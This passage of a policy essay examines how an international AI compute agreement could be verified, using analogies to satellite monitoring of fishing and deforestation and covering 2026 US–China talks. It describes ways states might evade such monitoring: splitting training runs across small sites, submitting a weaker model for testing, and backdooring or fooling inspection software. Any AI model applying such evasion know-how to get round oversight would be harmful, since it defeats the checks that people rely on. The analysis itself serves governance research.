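Investigators caught tankers sending false positions from their transponders by checking the reported spots on radar, which the crews did not control. An AI agreement would also start from self-reports of how many chips a state holds, where they are and which training runs it has begun. Inspectors could compare these reports with sales records and satellite estimates of each site's power.

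The International Atomic Energy Agency already compares what states report with what its inspectors collect and with other sources, such as news and tips from other states, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). One of the agency's databases gathers articles and social media posts twice a day. Software ranks them by likely relevance, and analysts confirm or discard each one by hand.

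Radar can detect a fishing boat without the crew's permission, but almost any instrument that could show what chips are computing needs the host state's permission. The host's staff could also tamper with several instruments at once, so a second instrument might fail whenever the first did. Satellites can independently check the size of a large data center, but not what it is used for.

### Expect activity to move below the threshold

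After Brazil began acting on satellite alerts, large landowners in Mato Grosso kept doing most of the state's clearing, but in patches too small for DETER to detect. The evidence that they chose small patches to avoid detection is only suggestive. Even on a generous estimate, a shift to clearing that PRODES doesn't count offset only about 13 percent of the fall in Amazon clearing.

A compute threshold would create a similar incentive. MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, warns in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study that monitoring large data centers encourages cheaters to spread training over many smaller ones. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100 chips need about 18 days for 10²⁵ operations. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each, which satellites would probably miss, would take just as long if they worked together at full speed, and about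 36 days if slow links between them halved that speed.

Brazil's PRODES partly addresses splitting by adding adjoining clearings together, even if a landholder cuts them in different years. An agreement could likewise count all the training of one model toward a single total, wherever and whenever it took place. Inspectors would first have to discover that different sites were working on the same model. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats a run split across companies or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a secret site.

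Splitting may also be more attractive for AI than for forests. A model trained at ten sites is as useful as one trained at a single site, while forty small pastures separated by trees are worth less than one large field. But large training runs need fast connections between chips. MIRI suggests that an agreement could limit those connections, and forest agencies have no comparable tool.

### Keep measuring apart from punishing

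Once Brazil punished people on the basis of PRODES, landholders had a reason to change what it recorded, so Richards and colleagues proposed separating measurement from enforcement. In an AI agreement, the vulnerable measure would be computing, which drafters count because it roughly indicates what a model can do. Unlike a hectare, which stays the same size, 10²⁵ operations produce a more capable model as training methods improve, so developers can reach a forbidden capability with a permitted amount of computing. Daley adds that models can gain abilities without a new training run by doing more computing when they answer a question.

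The AI equivalent of an independent forest map would be a regular test of what models can do, with no penalty attached. It would show whether the threshold still separated dangerous systems from harmless ones. But MIRI thinks AI is improving faster than evaluators' ability to test it. A state could also submit a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI suggests running the test in a secure part of the processor that confirms the tested model is the one in use, though it doubts that today's chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

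Rival powers would find it harder than Brazil to keep such a test free of consequences. A forest agency can leave some small clearings unpunished to keep its statistics accurate. But a government would be unlikely to ignore a test showing that its rival had built a dangerous system, even if the test was meant to carry no penalty. Knowing this, the rival would have little reason to cooperate.

### Write rules that the evidence can prove

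Few marine protection laws mention satellites or vessel tracking, and many say only that boats "should" stay away. Violations are much easier to prove from a ship's track when the law bans trawlers from moving below a set speed inside stated coordinates. Daley's model agreement between the United States and China also relies on limits that can be measured. Neither country could carry out a training run above a stated number of operations on listed chips without declaring it in advance and allowing monitoring. Inspectors can count chips and estimate operations, but they cannot measure whether a country is developing AI "responsibly".

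In fishing disputes, a court or ministry eventually decides whether the evidence is good enough, but two great powers have no such authority above them, so they have to negotiate the standard of proof. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which instruments couldn't always distinguish from earthquakes.

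Opponents of an agreement can also use doubts about verification to argue against it. Opponents of a nuclear test ban argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but whether anyone could do it unnoticed depended on disputed assumptions about geology and construction. Critics of a compute threshold could similarly present every imaginable way of splitting a training run as proof that nobody could verify the agreement.

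### Agree on the response before a breach

Ghana fined the owners of a Chinese trawler $1 million, then licensed the ship again even though they hadn't paid. A standing rule that blocked licenses for ships with unpaid fines would have removed that choice. Daley argues that parties to an AI agreement should likewise decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. These could increase in steps, from closer inspection to the suspension of reciprocal market access.

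Responses under an AI agreement would have to come much faster than under a forest agreement, because a clearing is still there a year later. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 42 hours, and its owner could copy the finished model before inspectors arrived. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenges.

Even so, an agreed penalty may not work against a great power. Brazil can cut a farm off from its buyers, but neither the United States nor China can make the other pay a fine. Each can mainly withdraw benefits such as trade or abandon its own restraint, and both steps also hurt the country that takes them. States also hesitate to reveal a violation if doing so would expose their intelligence methods, according to research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson cited in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021).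 Commercial satellite images reduce this problem because a government can publish them without giving away secrets.

### Factories, stakes and armies

An agreement could record the identity and destination of every new advanced chip before it leaves the factory, because only a few factories make them. Nobody could do this for every fish or tree. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centers partly because the chip supply chain is easier to secure. Inspectors could also verify a chip's identity using a secret key stored on it, which is harder to steal than a ship's IMO number.

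The harm from a single breach could be much greater for AI. A fishery can survive some poaching, so a watcher might reasonably accept a violation rate of 1 or 2 percent. If one hidden training run could give its owner a lasting military lead, that single breach could matter more than years of compliance. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modeled how the size of the prize affects the monitoring that a deal needs. In a simplified version that ignores the discounting of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat if

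(*p* + *d* × (1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *p* × *W* − *k*.

Here *p* is the chance that a secret program succeeds within a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitoring exposes a program that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, *W* is how much better off the state would be after success than after punishment, and *k* is the program's cost. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

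With invented values of 10 percent for *p*, 20 for *S* and 1 for *k*, the watcher needs at least a 17 percent chance of detecting the program in each period if *W* is 60, and at least 67 percent if *W* is 150. These figures assume, as the model does, that everyone learns immediately when a program succeeds. A state might be able to keep a finished AI model secret, which would raise the required chances to about 28 and 78 percent.

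The parties to an AI agreement would also be armed states, unlike nearly all the fishers and farmers that satellites now watch. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it would remain vulnerable to the other's weapons. A race whose winner might gain a lasting monopoly offers no such basis for restraint. Armed states also have to consider how a rival might use inspectors' findings in a war.

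### The trade-off between transparency and security

A watcher can often raise its chance of detecting a breach only by getting closer access, which may also reveal the other state's military weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watcher would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal. Suppose the watcher needs a 67 percent chance of detection, but the other state can safely allow only enough access for 50 percent. Then no level of inspection would satisfy both states, even though they would both be better off with an agreement.

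Coe and Vaynman find this problem in settings that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and that failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

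For AI, the severity of the trade-off depends on what else a data center is used for. Daley borrows Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's contrast between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and easy to recognize, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a plant full of commercial secrets. A large data center is as conspicuous as a silo, but its purpose is as hard to judge from outside as a fermenter's. The same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and intelligence work. An inspector who measured their activity could learn how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organizes training.

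Daley expects these problems to worsen one another. A state that fears spying restricts its data, which leaves doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents use those doubts to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

Scholars disagree about which part of this cycle matters most. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that politicians decide how much monitoring is adequate, within limits set by the technology. Responding to earlier work of this kind, Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks can block agreements only because states already refuse inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the hawks. A way to inspect without exposing secrets should produce more agreements if Coe and Vaynman are right, but if Gallagher is right, opponents could respond by demanding a higher standard of proof.

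### Could AI inspect without revealing data?

Vaynman (2021) suggests that better sensing doesn't always help, and asks whether a technology can be used to monitor a party without its consent, whether the watcher can prove what it collected, and whether the technology also helps cheaters hide.

| Technology | Watching without consent | Proving what was collected | Hiding violations | Effect on agreements |
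|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | Much better | Rarely an issue, since they need no access | Generally harder, though knowing what satellites can detect helps in making decoys | More likely |
| Drones | Better, but they may be shot down | Harder | Little direct effect | More likely if used from outside, less likely as an agreed inspection tool |
| AI | Faster analysis, with unpredictable errors | Much harder | Easier | Less likely |

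AI does badly in the third column because the inspected state can't tell what its rival's software will infer. A mounted camera has a known resolution and field of view, but governments keep their best algorithms secret, and nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches its results. Daley adds that a rival could store the data and reanalyze it years later with a stronger system.

Other proposals use computers to limit what an inspection discloses. MIRI suggests that AI could identify the kind of work a data center is doing without leaking sensitive data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data center, verified by both sides, where programs could analyze confidential records without exposing them. If the only output were a yes or no, each answer would reveal at most one bit, so daily answers would reveal at most 365 bits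 a year, about as much as 45 characters of plain text.

That limit applies only to the answers. Daley warns that even routine confirmations could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could combine them with satellite images, publications, and data on power use and hiring. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the same methods would protect a whole monitoring system from a hostile state.

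Both governments would also have to trust the inspection program, since either might hide a backdoor in it or learn how to fool it. If the program reported a breach, the accused state could blame a malfunction, and nobody could settle the argument without opening the confidential records. An inspection that reveals less also leaves less evidence to convince allies or the public. AI inspection would therefore probably ease the trade-off in routine checks that find no breach, but help much less in a dispute. Vaynman's concern seems strongest for software that one side runs in secret, and weaker for a program that both sides built and tested together.

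### Who would do the watching?

In Daley's model agreement, the United States and China would each be both watcher and watched. A technical office under their joint control would receive reports on chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other evidence, and request access if something looked wrong. Both countries also have their own satellites and intelligence agencies, so neither would depend entirely on the office. But Daley stresses that a real system would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips, cloud services and spare training capacity.

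An international body could include those countries, but none has the necessary powers yet. Krawec rates the feasibility of detailed hardware inventories as low for now, because only a central authority could compel companies to submit them. The nuclear test ban offers a precedent for shared monitoring. Vaynman notes that its member states understand well how its global network of seismic, underwater-sound, infrasound and radiation sensors works. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in that system. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of joint testing, which could start unofficially before any treaty.

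Countries without their own satellites or advanced chips would have less influence than either great power, but they could still take part. Krawec considers a public database of AI news, research papers, company announcements and chip shipments highly feasible because it needs no government's consent. Independent researchers could run it on behalf of any country, much as Global Fishing Watch tracks ships. It would be incomplete, and probably weakest on the secret sites that matter most. Any satellite images it used could also become unavailable in a crisis, as images of the Middle East did in 2026.

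Smaller states could also contribute as hosts and referees. Those with large data centers could make access for inspectors a condition of operating there. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have much stronger leverage because nearly all advanced chips depend on TSMC and ASML, which are based there. Daley suggests having a jointly trusted panel test claims about what monitoring can detect, and scientists from countries outside the race might be acceptable to both sides. But smaller states risk ending up mainly as the watched. *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (Dent, 2026) describes new American export controls as a serious effort to close loopholes in the chip trade, but with significant gaps.

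### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). During President Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, although the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the talks also mentioned jointly preventing the misuse of AI.

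The channel could one day carry the advance warning that Daley's agreement would require, but neither government has promised to declare its training runs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained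 how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The military commitment is much harder to verify than a compute threshold. An officer who approves every target a computer suggests is involved in the decision, and no satellite or chip log could show whether the officer thought about it. Harack and colleagues likewise expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, and are more hopeful about rules for data centers.

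The Shenzhen talks took place at a bad time for arms control. New START, the last binding agreement that gave the United States and Russia information about each other's strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). But states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in *War on the Rocks*.

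China would have to see some benefit in joining an international limit on AI. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. The US government tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.
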